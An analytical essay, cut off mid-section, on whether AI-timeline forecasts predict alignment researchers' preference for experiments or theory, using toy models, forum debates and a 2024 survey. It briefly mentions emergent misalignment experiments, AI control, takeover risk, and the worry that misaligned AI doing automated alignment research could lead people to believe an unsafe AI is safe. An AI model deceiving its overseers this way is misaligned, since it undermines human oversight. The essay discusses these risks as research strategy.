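# Do beliefs about AI timelines predict which alignment research people favour?

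## Timelines, kinds of alignment research, and what "predict" means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers disagree about when AI will become powerful enough to change the world on a large scale, and about what research would help. Some run experiments on the language models that companies sell today, while others work on mathematical and conceptual questions, such as what a goal or an agent is.

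According to a common account, people disagree about alignment methods because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within five years runs experiments because a theory that may take thirty years to mature would come too late, while someone who expects it late in the century has time to work on the theory. Nesov (2025), in the LessWrong forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, starts from this reasoning but disputes it, arguing that people could hand their unfinished theory to AI systems able to continue it. In a comment on the post, Kajus described the standard thinking, which is that if powerful AI is coming soon, researchers should choose work that produces results quickly, such as AI control (methods for keeping a possibly misaligned system from doing damage). *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the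 research organisation Forethought, states the more general premise that different strategies make sense if the wait is short than if it is long.

All of this concerns what researchers ought to do. Whether their actual preferences follow their forecasts is a separate question, and the answer depends on how we define "timeline", "kind of research" and "predict".

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a specified kind of AI arrives, so the definition of that AI matters a good deal. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many surveys ask instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means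 a system that can match people across most intellectual work. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the economy, state power and international security.

Neither term is precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, and finds it far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) conceded that most people who encountered the funder's definition understandably misunderstood it. Some forecasters therefore choose a threshold that is easier to check. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote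 the scenario *AI 2027*, at one time had a median of 2027 for AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A person could hold that view and still expect the economy as a whole to take another decade to change, so two dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

People usually summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. That throws away a lot. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who in 2026 write down their chances that AGI will have arrived by three dates:

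| | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Ana and Ben both have a median of 2036, but Ben gives seven times as much probability as Ana does to arrival within five years, and also to a wait of more than twenty years. If people reason as the common story supposes, Ben has more reason than Ana to want both quick experiments and slow theory. A survey that recorded only medians would miss this difference. Many people in this debate hold broad distributions like Ben's, as Forethought points out.

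Asking about a fixed period does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that AGI would come within five years. Ana would disagree, and quite possibly Ben would too, because he thinks it more likely than not that five years will pass without AGI.

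### Method, and the kind of AI assumed

"Empirical", "theoretical" and "prosaic" are not points along one scale, though the words often appear together as if they were. Empirical alignment research gets its main evidence from experiments on existing AI models, while theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, proofs or conceptual analysis. This difference in method roughly tracks a difference in training. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety technical research* points strong software engineers towards empirical work and people with a very strong background in maths or theoretical computer science towards theory.

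Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align advanced AI on the assumption that developers build it with roughly today's techniques. The term comes from Paul Christiano, who wrote an essay on it in 2016. He suggested that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They could take a large neural network, couple it to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and train the whole with some variant of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) judged the essay a good description of the present. "Prosaic" describes the AI rather than the research method, so someone who works only on proofs can still be doing prosaic alignment.

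All four combinations of method and assumption exist, but some are more common than others. The familiar one is empirical work on prosaic AI. For instance, researchers train a language model further on one narrow kind of bad conduct, then test whether it becomes deceptive or hostile in unrelated settings, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Agent foundations differs in both method and assumption. It is theoretical work on what agency, goals and rational choice are, and it aims to hold for any kind of AI. Some researchers in this area study the conditions under which an agent that rewrites itself will keep its original goals. That question applies to neural networks and to kinds of AI that haven't been invented yet.

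The common story leaves out theoretical work on prosaic AI. The clearest example is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that Christiano now heads. It describes its work as theoretical research on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Its researchers propose an algorithm and look for any plausible story about how it might eventually fail, which lets them reject most candidates without running them. They acknowledge that the approach may miss strategies that exploit some helpful structure in realistic models.

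This theory is nevertheless about machine learning as it exists. The usual way to learn how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center instead try to work this out from the network's internal structure, by estimating how statistical properties of the computation change from one step to the next. Their paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that such estimates beat random sampling by a significant margin for wide, untrained networks of a simple type with random weights. It also says that the researchers are a long way from doing anything similar with frontier models.

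Researchers can assume today's techniques in their work without being sure that powerful AI will use them. A reader asked under *ARC is hiring*, its call for applicants for early 2022, whether the centre took for granted that powerful AI would rest on machine learning. The reply was that machine learning was a plausible route and accounted for a significant part of the total risk, and that the work was reasonably likely to be useful even if AI took another route.

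The last combination is empirical work that does not assume prosaic AI. There is little of it, almost by definition, because experiments on existing models test today's techniques. Researchers do this work when they hope to learn something that will still apply after those techniques are replaced. For example, some groups compare how deep networks and human brains learn, looking for one theory of learning that covers both, though this arguably belongs with the prosaic work.

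The common story might be right about one of these axes and wrong about the other. If powerful AI arrives soon, there is less time to replace current techniques, so a short timeline is a fairly direct reason to assume prosaic AI. It is a much less direct reason to prefer experiments to proofs. People who group prosaic AI with short timelines, and often with slow takeoff (a gradual rise in AI's abilities instead of a sudden jump), will easily mistake the link between timelines and prosaic AI for a link between timelines and experiments.

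Christiano coined the term "prosaic", but he also uses the word to mean simply conventional, as when he calls the centre's theoretical programme a backup plan "if more prosaic methods break down". Someone who sorted researchers by searching their writings for "prosaic" would therefore misclassify him.

Favouring a kind of research can also mean different things: doing it, thinking it promising, or wanting others to fund it. A person may favour research in one of these senses but not another. Christiano has gone back to lead an ambitious theoretical project, yet he thinks that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with only a bit of effort going to fundamentally new methods like his own. He would count as favouring theory if we went by his job, but much less so if we went by how he thinks the field should divide its labour. Survey categories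 add to the ambiguity. In a comment on AE Studio's results, a representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, noted that what MATS calls "theory work" includes cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together, and that some of this is mainly empirical.

### Correlation, prediction and cause

In its weakest sense, "predict" means that beliefs about timelines and preferences about research are correlated. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two measures move together on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at −1 one falls in perfect step as the other rises. The square of r is the share of variation that the two measures have in common.

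AE Studio found a correlation of r = 0.19 between how steeply alignment researchers discount the future and how much they support theory. A questionnaire measured discounting by offering them smaller sums of money sooner or larger sums later. The company called the correlation moderate, but 0.19 squared is under 0.04, so the two measures share less than 4% of their variation, and a researcher's discounting is almost useless for predicting their view of theory. The company suggested that steep discounters feel less urgency about alignment and so find impractical work more appealing. This is a guess, because the questionnaire asked about money, not about when AGI will arrive. In an exploratory survey with dozens of possible pairings, a few correlations of this strength will appear by chance.

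A stronger claim is that a person's timeline still helps to predict which methods they prefer once their other beliefs and circumstances are known. Suppose that mathematicians tend to have longer timelines than engineers. Mathematicians also tend to go into theory, because they are good at it. Long timelines and theory would then be correlated across the field, even if timelines didn't predict research choices among mathematicians alone. Mathematical training would be a confounder, a third factor that influences both measures and so links them. The raw correlation might be enough for a funder guessing what an applicant works on, but testing whether timelines matter in their own right requires comparing people who are otherwise alike.

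The common story is a stronger claim than either of these, because it holds that timelines cause the preference. If a researcher's forecast changed and nothing else did, the researcher would come to favour different work. The ideal test would give a convincing new forecast to randomly chosen researchers and then track what they chose to work on. Short of that, the best evidence comes from people who changed their minds about timelines, though something else may have changed at the same time.

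A correlation near zero would not quite rule out that timelines influence which research people favour. Short timelines might lead some people to run quick experiments and others, persuaded by an argument like Nesov's, to write down as much theory as they can before AI systems take over the research. Timelines would then influence both groups, but the effects would cancel in the average.

### Individuals, organisations and the field

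These claims can be true at one level and false at another. The common story is about individuals, but much of the available evidence concerns organisations or the whole field, and inferring one from the other is risky. For example, a field might start with 100 researchers, half of them theorists. Over a few years, the average forecast gets shorter, language models make experiments easier to run, and 200 engineers join. The theorists' share falls from 50% to about 17% as forecasts shorten, even though no one has changed their timeline or method.

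Organisations can change in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's team for testing the abilities of AI models, ARC Evals, became a separate organisation, METR. Its departure made the centre more theoretical on average, without anyone having to revise a forecast. Without giving a date, the centre says that it expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it either grows more pessimistic about solving them or becomes big enough to branch out.

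There are two alternatives to the common story. The first is that timelines and method preference are independent, or nearly so. On this view, people choose their research according to their skills, their mentors, the available jobs and their view of what makes alignment hard, and forecasts have little influence. The proportion of theorists should then be about the same among people who expect AGI in five years as among those who expect it in thirty.

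The other rival explanation is that the method a person already uses shapes the timeline they report. This need not involve dishonesty. A researcher who works with the newest models every day sees each improvement and may well come to expect more of them soon. Self-interest could also shape timelines, since someone ten years into a theoretical programme has a motive to believe that there are ten more years to finish it. The commenter Charbel-Raphaël raised a related suspicion in reply to Nesov, asking whether people invested in long-horizon theory were looking for reasons to think it still worthwhile under short timelines. He was questioning how they value theory, not the dates they give. If he is right, though, a theorist can adopt a short timeline and carry on as before, which would weaken the correlation that the common story depends on.

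We would expect short timelines among experimenters under both the common story and its reversal, so a survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish the two. Knowing which change came first can help. A researcher who shortened their forecast in 2023 and dropped theory in 2024 fits the common story better than one who dropped theory first, although the release of one startling model could have prompted both changes.

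## Arguments about how timelines should affect the choice of research

The usual argument for letting timelines guide research is that work finished too late does no good. In a simple model, a research agenda takes L years and powerful AI arrives in T years. The agenda is worth V if it is finished before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is V × P(T > L), or V multiplied by the probability that AI arrives after the work is finished.

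### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the value of an alignment agenda. Suppose empirical work produces a benefit of 1 after two years and theory produces a benefit of 3 after ten. Suppose also that the probability of AI taking more than t years to arrive is P(T > t) = 2^(−t/m), where m is the median in years, so that this probability halves every m years. A person with a median of four years then thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will take more than four years to arrive and a 25% chance that it will take more than eight.

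| Median wait for AI | Value of empirical work | Value of theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4 years | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 15 years | 0.91 | 1.89 |

So someone who expects AI in fifteen years should do theory, and someone who expects it in four should run experiments. Both kinds of work lose value as the median gets shorter, but theory loses it much faster. They are equally good when 2^(8/m) = 3, which happens at a median of about five years. In general, the preference flips at

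m = (difference in completion times) ÷ log₂(ratio of payoffs).

If theory is worth 10 instead of 3, it becomes the better choice once the median timeline exceeds about 2.4 years, so a person with a four-year median should now do theory. If theory is worth 3 but takes twenty years, the median has to exceed about 11 years. If theory is worth no more than empirical work, it is never the better choice. Completion times affect this threshold more than value does. Doubling the gap between the completion times doubles the threshold, but halving the threshold requires squaring the ratio of theory's value to empirical work's.

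Two people who agree on all of these numbers and have the same median timeline can still have reason to choose different research. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both had a median of 2036 in 2026, but Ben's distribution was much broader. Suppose that experiments produce a benefit of 1 after five years and theory produces a benefit of 3 after twenty, in each case only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Ana thinks there is a 95% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2031 and a 5% chance that it won't have arrived by 2046, so she values experiments at 0.95 and theory at 0.15. Ben puts those chances at 65% and 35%, so he values experiments at 0.65 and theory at 1.05. Ana should therefore choose experiments, and Ben should choose theory.

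The philosopher Toby Ord applied this kind of reasoning to his own work in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. (On the curve above, a median of fifteen years gives almost the same figure.) He guessed that when someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have much effect, it is still their best option about half the time after considering them.

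The example assumes that theory is slow, which many theorists would dispute. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth proposed to resolve basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. His gut estimate of the median time to AGI was perhaps ten to fifteen years, and he thought the plan had a better than even chance of working in time, so he must have expected to finish before his own median date. *My research agenda and work* describes theory on an even tighter schedule. The agenda is to predict how the first transformative AI will work in enough detail to foresee how its alignment might fail, and to find remedies that developers could apply even if timelines are short and the work is rushed.

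Researchers could also do theoretical work on prosaic AI within a short timeline. *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes that researchers will make no major breakthroughs in most alignment techniques and will have to work with roughly the tools they have, but someone could still finish a proof about neural networks next year.

### Serial and parallel labour

The discussion so far has treated completion times as fixed, but a funder can shorten some projects by hiring more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for agent foundations, thinks hiring does little to speed up the work that matters most. He distinguishes parallel labour, which many people can do at once, from serial labour, whose steps must be done in order.

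In his toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that people can do in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers get all 900 person-years of parallel work done in exchange.

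Soares thinks that work close to observing how current systems behave is more parallel, because many people can make observations at once, while work that depends on finding the right concepts is more serial. He cites the history of mathematics and physics, where fields have often grown up around slightly wrong ideas, and it took a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to look for another, to replace those ideas.

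If he is right, extra funding helps theory less when time is short. Suppose that doubling the number of experimenters cuts their completion time from two years to one. With a median timeline of four years, the value of their work rises from 0.71 to 0.84. Doubling the number of theorists may make a good idea more likely, but theory still takes ten years. This strengthens the common story, at least for people deciding what to fund.

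Soares himself draws a different conclusion, because in his model success requires both serial and parallel labour. If AGI arrives in ten years, the 900 person-years of parallel work are not enough, so a theorist gains nothing by switching to experiments, whereas more time would help. He was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by citing the alignment progress that results. In his view, they are using up scarce serial time to gain parallel labour, which was never the limiting factor.

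How much serial time theory needs is very uncertain. Soares thought 25 years was optimistic, but that figure is from a toy model. Toby Ord made a similar point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), using a skyscraper whose builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He called this "serial depth" and said it was the factor he was least certain of, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. If theory has a value of 3 and takes four years, the model favours it when the median timeline is longer than about 1.3 years. If theory takes 25 years, the threshold is about 14.5 years. Most short-timeline researchers would therefore favour theory in the first case and experiments in the second.

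### Handing unfinished theory to AI

The model also assumes that unfinished theory is worthless. Nesov objects that it could still be useful to the AI systems that take over the research. People can direct those systems better if they already understand the lines of research involved. A partial theory lets them ask for something definite and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory (the study of rational choice), which have no hope of becoming practical soon through human effort alone. Control and the study of language models' internal workings are more likely to have uses in the short term anyway.

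If unfinished theory keeps a fraction h of its value, theory is worth V × [P(T > L) + h × P(T ≤ L)]. At a median of four years this is 0.53 + 2.47h, compared with 0.71 for experiments, so theory is again worth more once h exceeds about 7%. The threshold is higher at some shorter medians but never exceeds about 14%, because when AI is only a year or two away, experiments often don't finish in time either. Someone who puts h at 20% should therefore choose theory whatever their timeline, even if unfinished experiments also keep 20% of their value.

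That is a surprisingly low bar, though the model's assumption that h is constant favours theory. A project that stops after one year presumably leaves less to hand over than one that stops after nine. Also, h should count only what the human theorists add, so if AI systems would have worked out the same theory from scratch, the unfinished human version should add nothing to h.

Charbel-Raphaël, in a reply to Nesov, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing to give an AI researcher, but he thought that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by "probably a factor of 10". We can model this reduction in two ways. If it applies to theory as a whole, theory is worth at most 0.3 and loses easily at a median of four years. If it applies only to the unfinished part, so that h is 10%, theory is worth 0.78 at a median of four years and narrowly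 wins, but at three years it loses, 0.57 to 0.63. So a tenfold reduction may not be enough to defeat Nesov's argument.

Charbel-Raphaël's stronger point is that if AI is a few years away or less, an hour spent on theory is an hour not spent on safety experiments, monitoring or policy. He doubts that an unfinished theory is worth more than progress in those areas. We already compare theory with experiments in the model, but he is questioning the payoff of 3 that we gave to theory. He also worries that current agent foundations research might be misguided, in which case AI systems could inherit bad ideas and entrench them, making h negative.

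Somebody also has to assign AI systems to work on the theory. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out in the same thread that the leaders of AI companies are unlikely to assign AI labour to an agenda they don't respect. On this view, theorists should spend some time earning credibility and agreeing on how their work would help. Wentworth replied that outside researchers could direct the AI systems themselves as long as one company sold access to a nearly leading model, since no company stays far ahead of the others for long. Lucas Teixeira responded that companies would keep much more of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models to the public, for example if the models became too useful for cyberwarfare. I think Wentworth's reply works for small theoretical projects but less well for projects that need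 a large amount of AI labour.

Jurkovic also suggested putting off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier. This is a reason to do theory now, even for someone with a short timeline, so his advice doesn't all favour the same kind of research.

Automated alignment research may also produce results that people can't trust. The commenter Haiku objected that the AI people want to use for this research is itself misaligned. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't secretly trying to undermine it.

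This problem is probably worse for theory than for experiments. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to check because often people can only evaluate it by thinking about it. Companies have also started to automate empirical research, and Anthropic has tested AI agents on training methods meant to reduce failures such as deception. If unfinished experiments keep half their value because AI can easily continue them, the threshold for theory at a median of four years rises from 7% to 13%. But Carlsmith thinks automated empirical research could later help people automate conceptual research, so the difference may not last.

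Adding more AI researchers could also speed up research only to a limited extent. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises forecasts that assume research is "parallelizable without bound", so that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. According to the LessWrong version of the article, experiments also have serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for earlier ones. The time needed for Soares's 25-year chunks depends on how fast each AI researcher thinks. A thousand AI researchers working at human speed would still need 25 years, while a single one working fifty times faster would need six months, if nothing else delayed it.

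These replies imply that h is the product of several uncertain quantities. For example, suppose there is an even chance that anyone uses AI systems to work on a given theory, an even chance that the results are trustworthy, and that when both go well the human contribution preserves 30% of the theory's value. Then h is 7.5%, just above the threshold for a median of four years. Someone slightly more pessimistic would reject the conclusion without disputing Nesov's logic.

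Charbel-Raphaël suspected motivated reasoning, and Haiku more bluntly called the argument "just cope", but neither accusation changes any of these quantities. Theorists may well accept the handoff argument partly because it lets them carry on with their work, but experimenters have careers to protect too. The accusation is more useful as a prediction that theorists will put h higher than experimenters with the same timeline do.

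### Benefits that arrive before the theory is finished

David Manheim also defends theoretical research under short timelines, but his argument doesn't depend on AI finishing the work. He was responding in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of agent foundations. By Manheim's account, Yudkowsky had come to think there was too little time for agent foundations to have much effect, a conclusion Manheim called premature.

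Manheim argued that mathematical work also helps prosaic alignment. Many machine learning safety researchers are investigating problems that theorists identified years earlier, and current theory could do the same for research in the next few years. In the worked example, theory would then produce some value early as well as 3 at the end. With a median timeline of four years, theory matches empirical work if it also produces 0.25 after two years, a quarter of what empirical work produces by then. Manheim conceded that the connections may be more conceptual than direct, and he didn't try to estimate their size. It is also possible that theory identified the easy problems first and has less to offer now. But because 0.25 is a fairly modest requirement, I think this is a stronger argument than the handoff argument for people who distrust AI researchers.

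Manheim also questioned which deadline matters. If policy, human oversight and prosaic methods can keep the first AGI systems under control, but not superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), theorists could have an extra period of, optimistically, a decade or two. In a comment on Nesov's post, he made the related point that long timelines to superintelligence are possible even if something close to AGI arrives soon. If the extra period lasts at least ten years, theorists who start now will finish in time whenever AGI arrives. The probability of getting such a period then plays the same part in the model as h, so 7% is again enough at a median of four years. But this makes theory depend on other people's empirical and policy work, and if everyone took up theory, there might be nobody left to secure the extra time.

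Manheim's last argument was that shifting resources away from theory might make sense if language-model safety were badly short of funds, or if mathematicians were as good at machine learning as at mathematics, but he thought neither was true. In the model, we can represent a mathematician who is only half as productive at experiments by cutting the payoff of empirical work to 0.5. Her flip point then falls from five years to about three. An engineer whose payoff from theory is no higher than from experiments has no flip point. So if both have a median timeline of four years, the mathematician can be right to keep doing theory and the engineer can be right to keep doing experiments.

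### How much weight to give early and late scenarios

The model gives a success the same value no matter when AI arrives. But an extra researcher might make more difference in some scenarios than in others, and people argued about this well before the current debate.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work aimed at AI arriving within two decades with work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, so an extra unit of work adds more when the total is small. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so each researcher today accounts for a larger share of the total effort.

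He gathered estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where he worked. The median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, which implies that extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

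His second model favoured work on the late problem instead. It assumes that work attracts further work, so effort on each problem grows exponentially from the amount it has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had so far received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned slightly towards more focus on early AI. Each estimate came from only five to eight people, and he noted that their answers varied enough for one person's numbers to reverse another's conclusion.

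Even a rough comparison with Cotton-Barratt's figures shows that people with long timelines could reasonably favour either theory or experiments. In the worked example, theory scores 1.89 and experiments 0.91 for a person with a fifteen-year median. For experiments to win, a success in a world where AI arrives within ten years would have to count about 4.5 times as much as a success in a world where it arrives later. Leaving probability aside, Cotton-Barratt's first model gives the early problem 15 times as much weight as the later one, which would favour experiments. His second gives it 3 times as much, which would favour theory. The comparison is rough because his cut-off was twenty years instead of ten.

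He suggested preparing for early AI by working on the problem itself, such as how to give an AI human values, and for late AI by persuading more people to enter the field. In 2015 the question of how to give an AI human values was largely conceptual, so a short timeline was a reason to do conceptual research instead of recruiting. He hardly addressed the choice between theory and experiments, but he did say that expecting AI soon might push researchers to make assumptions about what kind of AI would arrive, which fits the link between short timelines and prosaic alignment.

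Ord had reached a similar view of long timelines a year earlier. He argued that the further away a danger is, the less we know about what would help, so specific research done decades ahead may turn out to address the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that such research was less than a tenth as valuable as the same work done later, while recruiting people or improving the field's direction could be ten times more valuable if done early. The expert survey he used had a median estimate of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so he recommended mostly recruitment, training and strategy for the following decade. He made an exception for research that would show whether the risk was credible or help the field gain academic respect.

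A long timeline gives theorists enough time to finish their work, but it is also a reason to delay starting, which complicates the common view that long timelines favour theoretical research. Only serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, clearly favours starting early, and Ord was unsure how much of the work had to be sequential. Someone with a median timeline of thirty years who followed his advice in 2014 would have recruited theorists rather than worked on theory themselves.

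The Forethought note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* revisits the question with current forecasts, comparing worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means the expected impact of work if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. People often say that short timelines have more leverage because they are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. The note adds that the value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future that follows would be, which may also depend on when automation happens.

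Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the value of the future in all three cases, assuming no takeover. Mia put it about 30% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and Will about 50% higher. Their main reasons were that a sudden transition in 2027 makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. On these estimates, a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

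The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend large sums effectively before 2027, so they should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided, the note tentatively favours focusing on even longer timelines. It warns that estimates made on another day could easily have produced a different ranking, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 30% and 50%. The difference between researchers and funders seems more reliable, so one person could sensibly do quick experiments while wanting donors to fund slow theoretical work.

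In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but he thought that broad timelines call for a balanced portfolio. That seems right to me for the field as a whole. Individuals still have to choose which part of the portfolio to work on, and for most people that choice will depend more on what they are good at.

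### When only theory can succeed

Some researchers think that experiments on current models can't solve the central problem, however much time there is. In the model, this view corresponds to a payoff of zero for empirical work, which makes theory the better choice at every median. As the median falls from fifteen years to two, the value of theory drops from 1.89 to 0.09, so the researcher has much less hope but still no reason to switch to experiments. Likewise, someone who thinks that only experiments can succeed will still choose them at a median of fifty years.

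People who believe only in theory might, however, leave alignment research if their timelines are short. If campaigning for slower AI development has a constant value of 0.3 to them, theory is worth less than that once their median timeline falls below about three years, and they should then go into policy. This would be hard to see in a survey of alignment researchers, because the people most affected by their timelines would have left the field. The short-timeline theorists who remained would make it look as though timelines had no effect.

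### What this implies for real researchers

Timelines should affect the choice of research most among people who think that both theory and experiments can succeed, that theory is more valuable but takes much longer, and that AI systems won't be able to do much with an unfinished theory. Among people who reject any of these beliefs, timelines should have little or no effect.

A survey might include ten researchers who each give a median of four years and ten who each give a median of fifteen. In each group, suppose three think that only theory can succeed, three think that only experiments can, and four accept the numbers in the worked example. Three of the ten with short timelines would then favour theory, compared with seven of the ten with long ones, giving a correlation of 0.4. Timelines fully determine the choices of four in ten of these researchers, but account for only 16% of the variation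 across the sample. If the four in each group also think that unfinished theory keeps a fifth of its value, the correlation falls to zero. It also falls to zero if the shorter median is six years instead of four, because both groups are then above the flip point.

For the same reason, most revisions to a forecast shouldn't change a person's choice of research. Someone who accepts the worked example should carry on with theory if their median falls from fifteen years to eight, but should switch to experiments after a smaller revision, from six years to four.

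## Surveys of researchers' timelines and research preferences

The most direct way to test whether timelines predict research preferences is to ask the same researchers when they expect AGI and which research they think is promising. Hardly anyone has done this. AE Studio asked both questions in spring 2024, but its write-up doesn't include an analysis of how the answers were related.

### The AE Studio survey

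AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom it found by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The online form took about fifteen minutes, and the company gave $40 to charity for each respondent who held a grant for alignment research. The form began with questions about respondents' backgrounds and roles in the field, followed by questionnaires on personality, moral outlook and attitudes to risk and delay. Respondents then rated statements about alignment on five-point scales, first giving their own view and later predicting the view of the field as a whole.

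Respondents saw most promise in evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Methods for controlling a model's behaviour, such as removing deception or editing the model directly, came next. Respondents were less keen on getting AI to solve alignment, and least keen on theory, which included provably safe designs and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction). Most didn't expect AGI within five years, or by spring 2029. The write-up doesn't define AGI, so respondents presumably used their own definitions.

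These averages seem to conflict with the common story, since a group that mostly didn't expect AGI soon put the slowest kind of research last. In the worked example, theory becomes the better choice once a person's median passes about five years, so most of these respondents should have favoured it. But AE Studio says only that most researchers "do not actively expect" AGI in that period, and those researchers may include people who chose the middle of the scale. Many researchers would also reject some of the example's numbers.

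AE Studio suspected instead that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because they can make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress there in the short term. If so, the ranking might be much the same whatever their timelines. The company has a stake in the question because it pursues neglected approaches that it says would mostly count as theory. It warned readers not to conclude that theorists should change jobs.

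In any case, averages can't show whether the people with long timelines were the ones who favoured theory. Take an invented sample of 120 researchers, of whom 40 expect AGI within five years, 80 don't, and 30 favour theory. Those totals are compatible with a link in either direction or with none:

| | Theorists among the 80 with long timelines | Theorists among the 40 with short timelines | Correlation between long timelines and theory |
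|---|---|---|---|
| Every theorist has a long timeline | 30 | 0 | 0.41 |
| No link | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Every theorist has a short timeline | 0 | 30 | −0.82 |

Respondents judged the field's ranking of research directions accurately, but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. This may help explain why the common story is popular, since someone who believes that the field expects AGI soon and prefers experiments could easily infer that the first causes the second. This is speculation, because AE Studio didn't ask respondents why they thought their colleagues preferred experiments.

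One reader who had abandoned the form partway through doubted the quality of the sample. Because the form was long and the company was new and little known, this reader expected the people who finished it to be junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. According to the write-up, 18% of respondents lead or help to lead an alignment organisation, which also suggests that they weren't all beginners, though some of those organisations may be very small.

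A bigger problem for this question is that the survey may have missed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center. Respondents who named their employers listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR and about twenty others, but neither of these two. Some people from those two organisations may have answered without naming them. If none answered, the survey missed two of the best-known groups of theorists, and these groups differ with each other over whether to assume prosaic AI.

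*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), the version on the company's own site, points readers to the anonymised answers and a tool for analysing them. Anyone can therefore calculate the missing correlation between timelines and method, but nobody appears to have published it. With 125 people, a correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.18, so a reanalysis could rule out a strong link but couldn't distinguish a weak one from none.

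It would also be limited by the timeline question, which asks how strongly people agree that AGI will come within five years. A person who expects AGI in 2035 and a person who expects it in 2070 could both strongly disagree. In the worked example, both would favour theory. But if theory takes twenty years instead of ten, only people whose median timeline is longer than about eleven years would favour it, and the survey can't separate them from people with shorter timelines who also strongly disagree.

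### A discount rate for money

The closest published result is the link, mentioned earlier, between discounting future money and supporting theory. AE Studio measured discounting with part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Psychologists usually score this questionnaire by assuming that a person values a sum A, due in D days, at A ÷ (1 + kD) today, where k is the person's discount rate. If k is 0.01, $100 due in 100 days is worth $50 now. A higher k means less patience.

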